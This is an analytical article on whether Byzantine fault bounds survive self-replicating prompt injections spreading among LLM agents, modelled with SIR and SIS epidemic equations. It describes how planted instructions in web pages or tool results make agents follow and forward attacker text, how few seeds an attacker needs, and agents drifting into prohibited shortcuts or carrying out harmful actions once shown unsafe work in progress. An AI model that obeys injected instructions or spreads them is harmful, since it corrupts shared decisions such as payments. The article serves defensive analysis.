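# Epidemic thresholds and the bound on faulty agents in multi-agent systems

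## What a fault bound promises and how spreading compromise threatens it

Computers that act together need a way to agree, even though some of them may fail or be taken over by an attacker. A fault bound is the largest number of faulty participants a group can contain while its agreement protocol keeps its guarantees. Computer scientists worked out the classic bounds around 1980 for redundant processors. An epidemic threshold, a term from the study of disease, is the point that separates infections that die out from infections that can grow. Both ideas apply to groups of AI agents, because an attacker who takes over one agent may use it to take over others.

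### Agents and the prompts that spread between them

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, store memories and exchange messages. It might use a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment service, and its memory can carry notes from one session to the next. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a job. For example, one might plan, another write the code and a third check it, with each agent's output becoming input for the others. Many of their messages are ordinary prose, but agents can also communicate through shared files or forum posts.

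An agent receives instructions and information in the same form. When it summarises an email thread, both its owner's request and the emails reach it as text. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker writes instructions into material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. As Chu (2026) explains in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, the attacker can do this without contacting the agent, by planting the text in a web page, document or database record that the agent will fetch. Chu traces nearly all such attacks to one flaw, which is that agents use what their tools return in their planning without marking how little trust it deserves. Messages between agents are also a weakness, since subordinate agents typically carry out a coordinating agent's instructions without checking them.

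A self-replicating prompt is text or an image that leads an agent to pass the same content to other agents. Two early experiments, Agent Smith (Xiangming Gu and colleagues, 2024) and the later Prompt Infection (Donghyun Lee, Mo Tiwari and Brando Miranda), established the idea. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. In Agent Smith, an adversarial image enters the memory of one simulated agent and spreads as agents interact in pairs. In Prompt Infection, text replicates from agent to agent. An infected agent is one that carries such a prompt and can pass it on. A seed is an infected agent whose infection came from outside the population. Digital signatures do not stop the spread, because they prove only which agent sent a message, and an infected agent's signature is still valid.

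An infected agent may forward the prompt and otherwise do its job well, which makes it hard to classify as correct or faulty. A worst-case guarantee requires counting all infected agents as faulty, since the author of the prompt may decide what they do next. Harm can also spread without infection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes correct agents that amplify what a compromised agent wrote into a shared environment. These agents do not count as faulty, because they still follow the rules of any agreement protocol they run.

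### Agreement, crashes and lies

Consensus is the task of getting all the honest participants to settle on the same decision. Suppose that four agents control a company's payments and release money only when the group agrees. If some honest agents conclude that the group approved a payment while others conclude that it refused, that is a failure of safety. If the agents exchange messages forever without deciding, that is a failure of liveness. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as safe if all nodes agree on the committed data, and live if every new operation eventually commits. A protocol has to provide both, because a group that never decides anything is safe but can never release a payment.

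Small language models mostly lose liveness when they negotiate. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of agents running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, which tried to settle on a single number by exchanging proposals and reasons. With no saboteur present, only 41.6% of runs ended in a valid agreement. When one to four saboteurs joined eight honest agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong value. The agents improvised in prose instead of running a classical protocol. The result therefore doesn't contradict the classical proofs, which are about participants that follow their instructions exactly.

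How participants fail matters as much as how many fail. A machine that crashes works correctly until it stops, and then it does nothing. A participant with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, adds that a Byzantine machine can look healthy from outside, for example by appearing to accept a request and then discarding it. An agent that follows an attacker's injected instructions fits this description well, since it can keep sending fluent and plausible messages.

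The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city who must all attack or all retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. Three generals cannot reliably agree if even one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders an attack, but a traitorous lieutenant tells the second lieutenant that the order was to retreat. The second lieutenant would receive the same two conflicting reports if the commander were the traitor and had sent each lieutenant a different order. He cannot tell the two cases apart, so no rule he follows can be right in both.

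### Where the one-third limit comes from

A more general argument for the same limit uses overlapping votes. Suppose one of the four payment agents may be faulty, so n = 4 and f = 1. The group acts on a decision once a quorum, or required number of agents, has voted for it. The quorum has to be three, because if it were four, the faulty agent could block every decision by staying silent. Any two sets of three agents drawn from four share at least two members, since 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. At most one of those two is faulty, so at least one honest agent belongs to both sets. An honest agent votes only once on a given payment, so "pay" and "do not pay" cannot both collect three votes.

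The scheme fails with three agents. The quorum can be no larger than two, and two quorums of two may share only one member, which may be the liar. The liar can then vote "pay" to one agent and "do not pay" to the other, so both decisions pass.

For any group size the calculation runs as follows:

- The group must be able to proceed without the f faulty agents, so a quorum can have at most n − f members.
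- Two quorums of that size share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members.
- The shared members must include an honest one even if every faulty agent is among them, so n − 2f must be greater than f.
- Hence n must be greater than 3f, or in whole numbers n ≥ 3f + 1.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a working protocol that meets this limit exactly, on networks that may delay, lose or reorder messages. Liskov later summarized the principle behind it as "we can trust the group but not the individuals".

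For a group of 100 agents, the limit is f = 33, with quorums of 67. One more faulty agent is enough to break the guarantee. With 34 faulty agents there are 66 honest ones, and an attacker who controls the faulty agents and can delay messages may split the honest ones into two halves of 33. If all 34 faulty agents then vote with both halves, each side has a valid quorum of 33 + 34 = 67 votes, and the group makes two opposite decisions. The faulty agents could also stay silent, which leaves 66 voters and no quorum. Neither attack works with 33 faulty agents, because the 67 honest agents can form a quorum on their own, but two conflicting quorums would need 68 honest votes between them.

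Simple majority voting has a higher limit of one half. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, shows that 2f + 1 copies of a program are enough if users take the majority output, because f + 1 correct copies outnumber f faulty ones. For 100 agents, that allows 49 faults. But the correct copies must all have processed the same requests in the same order, and getting them to do so is itself an agreement problem, which the one-half limit does not cover.

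Signatures and dependable timing can also raise the limit. If generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, a traitor can no longer misreport what the commander wrote, and Lamport and colleagues show that loyal lieutenants can then all follow the same order however many traitors there are. For consensus more broadly, rather than a single commander's order, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) gives a limit of (n − 1)/2 Byzantine faults when messages arrive within a known time, and (n − 1)/3 under weaker timing guarantees. One third is the natural limit to assume for agents that work over the internet.

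### The bound is an assumption

Nothing in this arithmetic keeps the number of faulty agents at 33. The designer chooses f, and the proof assumes it holds. Schneider defines a system as tolerating f faults if it meets its specification *provided* that no more than f components fail during some interval of interest. If more fail, the system may keep working, but nobody can guarantee it. The protocol has no step that counts faulty agents, so it gives no warning when a thirty-fourth agent fails. Such a step would be hard to add, because a Byzantine agent may look healthy to its peers.

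Designers typically set the bound on faulty machines using statistics on how often components fail, according to Schneider. In an example from Frank and colleagues, each of four machines has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, and Castro and Liskov's protocol is both safe and live with a probability of 99.94%. The remaining 0.06% is the chance that two or more machines are faulty at once. If a single cause instead brings down all four together, the bound breaks 1% of the time, about seventeen times as often, even though each machine still has the same 1% chance of being faulty.

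Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and say that under attack someone has to take steps to make this true, for instance by giving each machine different software, a different root password and a different administrator. The assumption is needed to argue that f is large enough. The quorum arithmetic doesn't depend on it, because it allows one adversary to direct all the faulty machines.

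That argument is harder to make for language-model agents. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) calls the independence assumption unsafe for them, because agents that share a model family or a prompt may all fail in the same way on the same input. Contagion undermines the assumption further, because one agent's failure causes the next. In 20 test scenarios, Wu and colleagues found that agents on four model setups carried out harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks. When the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work already in progress, the figure rose to 40–95%. The normal-task rates would therefore be a poor basis for setting f in a population where agents hand each other their work.

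### The argument from spreading compromise

Chu draws a strong conclusion from all this. The standard model of Byzantine faults, on Chu's account, assumes a fixed and known number of faulty agents, whereas the compromised share of a real multi-agent system can change as infections spread. Together with the randomness and opacity of language models, this is said to make the classical guarantees "inapplicable" to networks of such agents. The part about infection can be set out in four steps:

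1. A protocol's guarantee holds only while the number of faulty agents stays at or below f.
2. Compromise can pass from one agent to another.
3. New infections therefore rise with the number of agents already infected.
4. So the bound holds only if recovery outpaces transmission.

Chu's position still has to be tested, but its wording already goes too far in one respect. The classical results require an upper limit on the number of faulty agents, not a fixed number. In a group of 100, the number can vary anywhere between 0 and 33 and the proof still holds. If the share of faulty agents changes over time, the number may not stay within that limit. Whether it does depends on rates of infection and recovery, which agreement protocols do not address.

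There is good experimental evidence that compromise can pass between agents. Besides the early demonstrations, *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-propagating attack that agents never corrected on their own, so any recovery required outside intervention, such as an operator's reset. Wu and colleagues argue that collective failure can emerge when propagation outpaces correction and containment, but they state that their tests do not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

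An infection can spread faster than an ordinary attacker because each compromised agent can compromise others. An attacker who compromises one agent per round, starting from one, needs 33 rounds to reach the thirty-fourth agent in a group of 100. If instead every infected agent infects one agent chosen at random in each round, and none recovers, the expected number of infected agents passes 33 in the sixth round, even allowing for contacts with agents that are already infected. Growth slows once most of the group is infected, because few agents are left to infect, but by then the number of infected agents has already exceeded the bound.

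The conclusion is the weakest part. "Outpaces" needs a definition, and epidemiologists have one in the reproduction number, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects before it recovers. Even then, the word "only" is doubtful, because transmission might outpace recovery at first and the infection then level off at a fifth of the agents, which is within the bound. Fast recovery is also not enough by itself, since an attacker who infects 34 of the 100 agents at once breaks the bound before any of them can recover.

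## The epidemic threshold: when an infection grows and when it dies out

An infection can grow only if its reproduction number, R0, is above 1, so "recovery outpaces transmission" can be read as "R0 is below 1". Two standard models, SIR and SIS, share this threshold but differ a good deal in how far they predict an infection will spread above it, because a cleaned agent can catch the infection again only in the SIS model.

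### The SIR equations

Both models assume a well-mixed population, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If each infected agent reaches k others per hour, and each contact infects a susceptible agent with probability p, the transmission rate is β = k × p. With four contacts an hour and a 10% chance per contact, β is 0.4 new infections per hour. The recovery rate, γ, covers every way an agent stops being infected. An infection lasts 1/γ on average, so if γ is 0.2 per hour, the average is five hours. These numbers are invented and will be used as the example from here on.

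The SIR model sorts agents into susceptible, infected and recovered. Writing s, i and r for the fractions in each group, it consists of three equations:

- ds/dt = −βsi. Infected agents make potentially infectious contacts at a combined rate of βi, but only a fraction s of those contacts reach a susceptible agent. New infections therefore reduce the susceptible group at the rate βsi.
- di/dt = βsi − γi. The infected group gains those same agents and loses a share γ of its members per hour to recovery.
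- dr/dt = γi. Recovered agents collect in the third group and stay there.

These equations come from Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), where they are a special case of a more general model in which infectiousness and the chance of recovery both vary with the time since infection. Kermack and McKendrick compared the special case with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06 and found a rough match, though they warned that none of its assumptions strictly held there.

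They expressed their threshold as a population density, below which no epidemic could occur. Modern textbooks mostly use fractions of the population instead, with a β that does not depend on population size. Hethcote (2000), in *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases*, defends this choice with data on five human diseases, which suggest that people in large communities have only slightly more infectious contacts than people in small ones. This may not be true of agents. An agent that messages a fixed team has the same k however many other teams exist, but if it posts to a forum that every agent reads, k and R0 rise with the number of readers. An infection that would die out among 100 agents may then grow among 1,000.

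### Growth, decline and chance

At the start of an outbreak nearly every agent is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt = (β − γ)i. The infection therefore changes exponentially at the rate β − γ, growing if β is larger than γ and shrinking if β is smaller. An infected agent causes β new infections per hour for an average of 1/γ hours, so R0 = β/γ, and the infection grows if R0 is above 1. In the example, R0 is 0.4/0.2 = 2.

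Wu and colleagues write R0 for agents as the number of handoffs an infected session makes before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts what it receives. If that chance is 40%, two handoffs give an R0 of 0.8 and three give 1.2. A test of single handoffs cannot show whether a population is above or below the threshold, because it measures neither the number of handoffs nor the time to recovery.

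R0 also doesn't measure how fast an infection spreads. In the example, the infected fraction initially doubles about every three and a half hours (ln 2 divided by 0.2). If both rates were ten times higher, R0 would still be 2, but the doubling time would be 21 minutes, which might not give a human operator enough time to react.

The early doubling time also depends on how recovery times vary between infections. A constant γ means that an agent infected a minute ago is as likely to recover in the next hour as one infected yesterday. If every infection instead lasted exactly five hours, R0 would still be 2, but the early doubling time would fall to about 2.2 hours, because no agent would recover soon after infection.

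An infection with R0 below 1 can still spread before it dies out. At R0 = 0.8, one seed infects 0.8 agents on average, those infect 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 infected agents, including the seed. At R0 = 0.95, the total is 20. An attacker who keeps planting seeds could therefore keep a fair number of agents infected, even though every chain eventually dies out.

Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, explains that an outbreak with R0 above 1 can still die out by chance while only a few individuals are infected. In the example, a single seed has a one-in-three chance of recovering before it infects anyone, which is γ/(β + γ). Including chains of infection that start and then die out raises the chance of failure to 1/R0, or one half. With five independent seeds, the chance that all of them fail is only about 3%, so an attacker needs only a few seeds to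 make an outbreak nearly certain. The equations leave out this chance of failure because they treat the infected fraction as a smooth quantity that can shrink without ever reaching zero.

### When cleaned agents can catch the infection again

In the SIS model there is no recovered group. Every agent is either infected or susceptible, so s = 1 − i, and a single equation is enough:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

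The infection is steady when the right-hand side is zero. One solution is i = 0, with no infection at all. The other requires β(1 − i) = γ, which gives the endemic level:

i = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R0

At this level only a fraction 1/R0 of agents remain susceptible. An infected agent still makes enough contacts to infect R0 others, but most of them may already be infected, and on average it infects exactly one. Hethcote (1989), in *Three Basic Epidemiological Models*, solves the equation and shows that any initial infection, however small, tends to this level if R0 is above 1 and to zero otherwise. The size of the initial infection affects only the timing. With R0 = 2 and the rates in the example, an infection that starts in 1% of agents reaches 25% after about 20 hours and then levels off towards 50%. If an attacker instead infected 80% of the agents at the start, the infected fraction would fall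 towards 50%.

The endemic level rises gradually from zero as R0 passes 1. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) classifies the crossing as a transcritical bifurcation, a point at which the infection-free and endemic states meet. At R0 = 1.1 the endemic level is only 9%. A population slightly over the threshold thus has a persistent but small infection, so narrowly failing to get R0 below 1 need not be a disaster.

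Even when the infection level is steady, the infected agents keep changing. Among 100 agents at the 50% level with γ at 0.2 per hour, about ten recover each hour and about ten others become infected. Chance also moves the total up and down. For 100 agents at R0 = 2, the standard deviation is about seven agents, using the usual approximation of the square root of 100/R0. A large enough dip would end the infection. Shabani and Täuber (2026), in *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction*, point out that every finite SIS population eventually loses its infection this way if nobody reintroduces it. But well above the threshold, the average wait can grow exponentially with the size of the population, so an operator should not count on extinction in a large one.

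Published values of R0 are not always comparable, because not every paper uses the symbol for the same quantity. *AgentWorm* models a population of 40,000 agents with SIS equations and labels its curves with an "R0" equal to k times p, the number of new infections per infected agent per cycle. For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five language models tested, the label is 2.00. That figure does not account for how long infections last. When operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the paper's ratio of transmission to recovery is about 21. The paper projects an endemic level of 95%, which is consistent with a ratio of 21, while an R0 of 2 would imply 50%.

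### When recovery brings immunity

An SIR infection can't settle at an endemic level, because it uses up the agents it needs. It rises to a peak and then declines to zero. The height of the peak follows from dividing the equation for i by the equation for s, which removes time:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0 s)

Integrating this shows that the quantity i + s − (ln s)/R0 keeps the same value throughout the outbreak. If the seed is tiny, i starts near 0 and s near 1, so the value is 1. The infected fraction stops growing when βs = γ, that is, when s has fallen to 1/R0. Substituting this value of s gives the peak infected fraction:

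peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

New infections continue after the peak, but recoveries now outnumber them. Let z be the fraction of agents that the outbreak infects in total. At the end i is 0 and s is 1 − z, and putting these into the same conserved quantity gives the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

This result also has a more direct explanation. If a fraction z of the agents become infected and each makes R0 potentially infectious contacts, every agent in the population receives R0 × z of them on average. When contacts fall at random, an agent receives none, and so escapes infection, with probability exp(−R0 z). The infected fraction is therefore z = 1 − exp(−R0 z). This equation has no solution in elementary functions, but it can easily be solved by trial and error. For R0 = 2, substituting z = 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 0.798, close to the solution of 0.797.

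| R0 | SIS: endemic level | SIR: peak infected at once | SIR: total ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% |

The choice of model matters most at low R0. At R0 = 1.5, the SIS endemic level is about five times the SIR peak, while at R0 = 3 it is just over twice the peak. In the SIR model at R0 = 1.5, more than half of all agents catch the infection at some point, but no more than 6% have it at any one time. Whether a one-third fault bound holds during such an outbreak therefore depends on whether it limits the number of agents infected at one time or the total ever infected.

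Some agents escape infection even at R0 = 3. Kermack and McKendrick showed in 1927 that an epidemic can end without running out of people to infect and without the germ growing weaker, both common explanations at the time. Once the susceptible group falls below the threshold, an infected individual is more likely to recover than to infect someone new. New infections continue past that point because many individuals are still infected. At R0 = 2, half the population is still susceptible at the peak, and about 30% of the population catches the infection afterwards.

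The SIR figures in the table hold only for a tiny seed. A larger seed raises the peak, so limiting the peak means limiting the seed as well as R0. An attacker who first infects 10% of agents at R0 = 1.5 produces a peak of 13%, more than double the figure in the table. If the seed is so large that fewer than 1/R0 of agents remain susceptible, the infected fraction falls from the start and the peak is the seed itself.

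### Which model fits an agent

Epidemiologists use SIR when recovery brings immunity and SIS when it doesn't. Hethcote assigns measles and mumps to SIR and gonorrhea to SIS. Researchers usually model computer viruses with SIS, as *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) does, because a cleaned machine can catch the same virus again.

Which epidemic model fits an agent depends on how the agent recovers. If an operator wipes its memory and restarts it with the same language model and instructions, it will respond to the same prompt much as it did before. It is then susceptible again, so SIS fits. *AgentWorm* uses SIS for this reason. Wu and colleagues include a recovered state, but they let a reset session return to the susceptible state and say that recovery does not give permanent immunity.

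SIR fits better if the operator also blocks reinfection, for example with a filter that recognises the prompt, a warning in the agent's instructions or a setting that stops the agent from saving instructions from strangers. Permanently disconnecting an infected agent has the same effect in the equations, since the agent can neither catch nor pass on the infection, though the group loses a member. Immunity may also wear off. If a filter recognises only one wording, an attacker can make the agents it protects susceptible again by rewriting the prompt. Epidemiologists model fading immunity with SIRS, a hybrid that behaves more like SIS than SIR over a long enough period.

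Researchers sometimes build immunity into a simulation without testing whether agents acquire it, so the simulation is no evidence that real agents would. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) uses an SIR process to determine which agents an extremist narrative reaches. In each step, an infected agent infects each susceptible neighbour with probability 0.45, and an ordinary infected agent recovers with probability 0.1 and can't be infected again. The extremist agents never recover. The threshold argument doesn't apply to such sources, because they keep starting new infections even when R0 is below 1.

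Fitting both models to observed behaviour gives a more direct check. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulated an evacuation in which alarm spread through a crowd of language-model agents and subsided once they reached safety. An SIS curve followed the combined runs with a typical error of 0.076 in the alarmed fraction. But with one fixed pair of rates, neither SIS nor SIR could reproduce both the spread and the decline of alarm. The data from individual runs did not determine β and γ separately, though their ratio was comparatively stable. This would be expected if the curve levels off, because the plateau depends only on the ratio. The result is weak evidence about which model suits prompt infections, since alarm is not a self-replicating prompt and leaving danger is not the same as being cleaned. But it suggests that R0, and with it the endemic level, may be easier to estimate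 than the speed of an outbreak.

### How many agents must be immune

An operator who can protect agents in advance does not have to protect all of them. If a fraction v is immune, at most 1 − v of the population is susceptible, and an infected agent infects at most R0(1 − v) others on average. The infection cannot grow if this is no more than 1, which requires:

v ≥ 1 − 1/R0

That is half the agents at R0 = 2 and two thirds at R0 = 3. The formula matches the SIS endemic level because in both cases growth stops when the susceptible fraction falls to 1/R0. Hethcote estimates 80% for smallpox, with an R0 of about 5, and 94% for measles, with an R0 of about 16.

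When protection sometimes fails, more of the population has to receive it. Hethcote divides the share that must be immune by the fraction of vaccinations that work, so a measles vaccine that is 95% effective has to reach 99% of people. The same calculation applies to patches. If a patch makes 80% of the agents that receive it immune, an operator facing an R0 of 3 has to install it on 83% of them. At an R0 above 5, even installing it on every agent is not enough, and the operator also has to reduce contacts (k) or clean infected agents faster (γ). Halving k lowers R0 as much as doubling γ.

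The immune agents must also be spread evenly through the population. According to Hethcote, smallpox persisted in some countries with high vaccination rates mainly because vaccinations were unevenly distributed. An operator who patches two thirds of all agents but leaves one closely connected team unpatched could face the same problem, since R0 within that team may still be above 1.

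## What "bounded" means: a fixed number or a fraction, at one moment or over time

The argument from spreading compromise is correct for only some fault bounds. Those bounds hold only if recovery outpaces transmission, which means an R0 below 1. A protocol may tolerate a fixed number of faulty agents or a fixed share of the group, however large it becomes. As before, every infected agent counts as faulty. The limit may apply to the agents infected at one moment or to all those infected so far.

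### A fixed number of faulty agents

Suppose a protocol tolerates 33 faulty agents among 100, and its operator keeps the limit at 33 as the group grows to 1,000. One practical reason to do so is that decisions need fewer votes. To tolerate f faults, any two quorums must share more than f members, so a group of 1,000 needs 667 votes per decision to tolerate 333 faults, but only 517 to tolerate 33.

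Britton and Pardoux (2018) prove in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* that if R0 is 1 or less, the total size of an outbreak from a single seed is "bounded in probability" as the population grows. An operator can therefore choose an acceptable risk and find a single f that keeps the risk of more than f infections that low in any large population. For a 1% risk, f has to be about 10 at R0 = 0.5 and about 140 at R0 = 0.9, if every infection lasts equally long.

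The proof uses a branching process, a model in which each infected agent infects a random number of others, independently of the other infected agents. A real outbreak differs from this model only when a contact reaches an agent that has already caught the infection. Among 10,000 agents, the chance that this happens in the first 33 contacts is below 6%. Among 100 agents, it is almost certain, so the branching process overstates outbreaks in small groups.

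Above the threshold, an outbreak either dies out early or infects a share of the whole population. At R0 = 1.1, the SIS endemic level is 9%, which is 9 agents out of 100 or 91 out of 1,000. The infection exceeds a fixed limit of 33 agents once the population passes about 370. With immunity, the peak is only 0.4% of agents, so the limit holds up to a population of nearly 8,000. A single seed at this R0 has only a 9% chance of starting a large outbreak, but each new seed adds another chance. The claim that R0 must not exceed 1 is therefore correct when the bound is a fixed number of faults and the population grows.

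*Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics* (Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, 2012) shows that at exactly R0 = 1, the average outbreak size grows as the cube root of the population, and the size of the largest outbreaks grows as its two-thirds power. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky checked the cube-root law in simulated populations of up to a billion. Most outbreaks at the threshold are small, but rare large ones make the average increase without limit as the population grows.

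The threshold is also blurred in small groups. According to Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, the width of the blurred zone around R0 = 1 is roughly one divided by the cube root of the population, or about 0.2 for 100 agents and 0.01 for a million. By their formula for outbreak sizes, the chance that an outbreak from one seed exceeds a limit of 33 agents in total, including the seed, rises gradually, from about 6% at R0 = 0.9 to 10% at R0 = 1 and 15% at R0 = 1.1. An operator with a small f therefore gains little by moving R0 from just above 1 to just below it.

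### A fixed share of the population

Protocols that tolerate just under one third of their members can tolerate more faults as they grow, and for them the claim is too strong. Let φ be the share of agents that may be faulty. In the SIS model, a small infection rises towards the endemic level without overshooting it, so the bound holds if 1 − 1/R0 is no more than φ. This gives:

R0 ≤ 1/(1 − φ)

For a limit of one third, the highest allowed R0 is 1.5, and for one half it is 2. In the SIR model, the peak stays within φ if (1 + ln R0)/R0 is at least 1 − φ, which has to be solved for R0 by trial and error. If the limit applies to the total ever infected, the final-size equation gives R0 ≤ −ln(1 − φ)/φ. The table shows the highest R0 that each limit allows, for a tiny seed in a large population.

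| Share that may be faulty | SIS: endemic level | SIR: peak infected at once | SIR: total ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.70 | 1.05 |
| One third | 1.50 | 3.28 | 1.22 |
| One half | 2.00 | 5.36 | 1.39 |

The difference affects how fast an operator has to clean agents. At the earlier example's transmission rate of 0.4 per hour, infections can last at most 2.5 hours on average if R0 is to fall to 1. Keeping the infected share within one third allows 3.75 hours if cleaned agents can be infected again, and 8.2 hours if they become immune. With immunity, an operator who insisted that recovery outpace transmission would be cleaning agents more than three times as fast as the one-third bound requires.

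These limits do not allow for random variation. When R0 is 1.5, the SIS model predicts that one third of agents are infected *on average*, but the actual number varies around that average. Nåsell (2022), in *Approximations of the Quasi-Stationary Distribution of a Logistic SIS Model*, tested formulas for how the number infected varies while an infection persists. One formula predicts that more than 33 of 100 agents will be infected about 39% of the time at R0 = 1.5. At R0 = 1.25, this happens a few per cent of the time, which is still several hours a week.

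Larger groups need a smaller margin. By the same square-root approximation, the standard deviation at R0 = 1.5 is about 8 agents in a group of 100 and 82 agents, or less than 1% of the population, in a group of 10,000. To keep the average two standard deviations below one third, R0 has to be at most about 1.17 for 100 agents and about 1.46 for 10,000.

### Infected now or infected so far

If agents become immune once they recover, an infection with an R0 of 3 eventually reaches 94% of them but stays under a one-third limit throughout, because some recover before others catch it. At the peak, 67% have caught the infection and 37% have already recovered, so 30% are infected. In a group of 100, that is only three agents below the limit of 33, so chance could push some outbreaks over it.

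Counting only current infections makes sense if a recovered agent is as good as one that was never infected. This may not be the case, for at least three reasons:

- **Leaked keys.** An infected agent may send its private signing key to the attacker. Resetting the agent doesn't get the key back, and the attacker can go on signing votes in its name until the operator replaces the key. An attacker with 34 keys has 34 faulty voters in a group of 100, even if every agent is now clean.
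- **Signed votes.** An infected agent may sign a vote to refuse a payment, which the attacker saves. Once cleaned, the agent votes honestly to approve the same payment, and now two valid but conflicting votes exist. If this happens to 34 agents before the decision closes, the attacker may be able to assemble a quorum for each outcome, though few of those agents were infected at the same time.
- **Stored records.** Agents may keep copies of past decisions, which an infected agent can alter. If a reset removes the prompt but leaves the altered record, the agent will go on giving wrong answers about the past.

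In each case the agent stays faulty after its infection has ended. The bound therefore applies to the total number of agents infected since the operator last replaced the keys, discarded the old votes or restored the records. Some protocols account for this by counting faults per time window.

The cumulative limits are much stricter. With immunity, R0 has to stay below 1.22 to keep the share of agents ever infected within one third, compared with 3.28 for the peak. Without immunity, any R0 above 1 eventually breaks the limit, because the infection keeps moving to new agents. At the endemic level, each susceptible agent catches the infection at a rate of β − γ. If β = 0.22 and γ = 0.2 per hour, R0 is 1.1 and only 9% of agents are infected at a time at that level. Starting from there, the share ever infected passes one third in about 16 hours.

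### Outbreaks below the threshold

If R0 is below 1, every chain of infections ends, but it can infect more agents than the bound allows before it does. An outbreak that starts with one infected agent reaches an average of 1/(1 − R0) agents, including the first, which is 2 at R0 = 0.5 and 10 at R0 = 0.9. Individual outbreaks vary widely in size.

The variation depends on how many agents each infected agent goes on to infect. If every infection lasts equally long and contacts happen at random, that number follows a Poisson distribution with mean R0. Britton and Pardoux show that the total outbreak size Z then follows the Borel distribution:

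P(Z = k) = exp(−R0 k) (R0 k)^(k−1) / k!

Adding up the probabilities for every k above 33 gives the chance that one seed exceeds the limit. This is about 6.5% at R0 = 0.9 and 2.7 in 100,000 at R0 = 0.5.

The SIR and SIS equations assume instead that agents recover at a constant rate, so some infections last much longer than others. Agents with long infections infect many others, while a larger share of agents infect nobody. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky's formula for this case gives a slightly lower risk at R0 = 0.9 but a ten times higher risk at R0 = 0.5, where only an unusually long chain can reach 34 agents.

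It is much less likely that more than 33 agents are infected *at once*. With a constant recovery rate, the odds that the next event in an outbreak is an infection rather than a recovery are R0 to 1. Each infection raises the number infected by one, and each recovery lowers it by one. The number therefore changes like the coins of a gambler who starts with one, bets one at a time, and plays until he has 34 or none. The chance of reaching 34 is (1/R0 − 1)/((1/R0)^34 − 1).

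| R0 | Average total | Over 33 in total, equal durations | Over 33 in total, constant recovery rate | Over 33 at once, constant recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.03% | less than one in a billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

All these figures are for one seed in a population so large that infected agents never run out of others to infect. The risks are lower in a group of 100. For an SIS infection at R0 = 0.9 that has not yet died out, the formula Nåsell recommends below the threshold gives an average of about 5 infected agents in a group of 100, compared with 10 in an unlimited population.

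An attacker can also try more than once. At R0 = 0.9 and with equal durations, ten separate seeds give about an even chance that at least one of them infects more than 33 agents. Four seeds planted together lead to 40 infections on average. At R0 = 0.5, 10,000 separate seeds give only about a one-in-four chance of an outbreak that large. Bringing R0 well below 1 gives far more protection than bringing it just under 1.

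If agents have different roles, the size of an outbreak also depends on which type of agent is infected first. Wu and colleagues extend the formula for average outbreak size to several types of agent, using a table of how many agents of each type one infected agent infects. Suppose an infected coordinator infects four workers on average, and an infected worker infects 0.2 coordinators. Over two steps the infection multiplies by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so R0 per step is the square root of that, about 0.89. An outbreak then reaches 6 agents on average if it starts with a worker and 25 if it starts with a coordinator, a difference that a single average for the whole population would hide.

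### Steady seeding

So far each outbreak has started from a few seeds and then run its course. In practice seeds may keep arriving, for example because agents keep visiting a web page that contains the prompt. Seeds may also arise without an attacker. Wu and colleagues describe agents that drift into a prohibited shortcut during ordinary work and then pass the idea on. If this happens once in a million decisions, a population that makes a million decisions has a 63% chance of producing at least one such seed.

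Let s be the number of new seeds per hour and I the number of infected agents. While infection is rare, infected agents cause βI new infections per hour and γI of them recover, so:

dI/dt = s + βI − γI

The average settles where the right-hand side is zero, at I = s/(γ − β). This requires recovery to be faster than transmission, since otherwise the infection grows until few agents are left to infect. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5 per hour, R0 is 0.8, and one seed per hour keeps an average of 10 agents infected, while 3.3 seeds per hour keep 33 infected. Near the threshold, a small change in either rate has a large effect. If γ fell to 0.42, one seed per hour would keep 50 agents infected.

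The average again understates the risk. Kobayashi (2020) finds in *Stochastic Modeling of an Infectious Disease, Part I* that, with this combination of outside arrivals, transmission and recovery, the number infected follows a form of the negative binomial distribution, which has a long tail. In the example with one seed per hour, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 7. More than 33 agents are infected at once about 0.8% of the time, or more than an hour a week.

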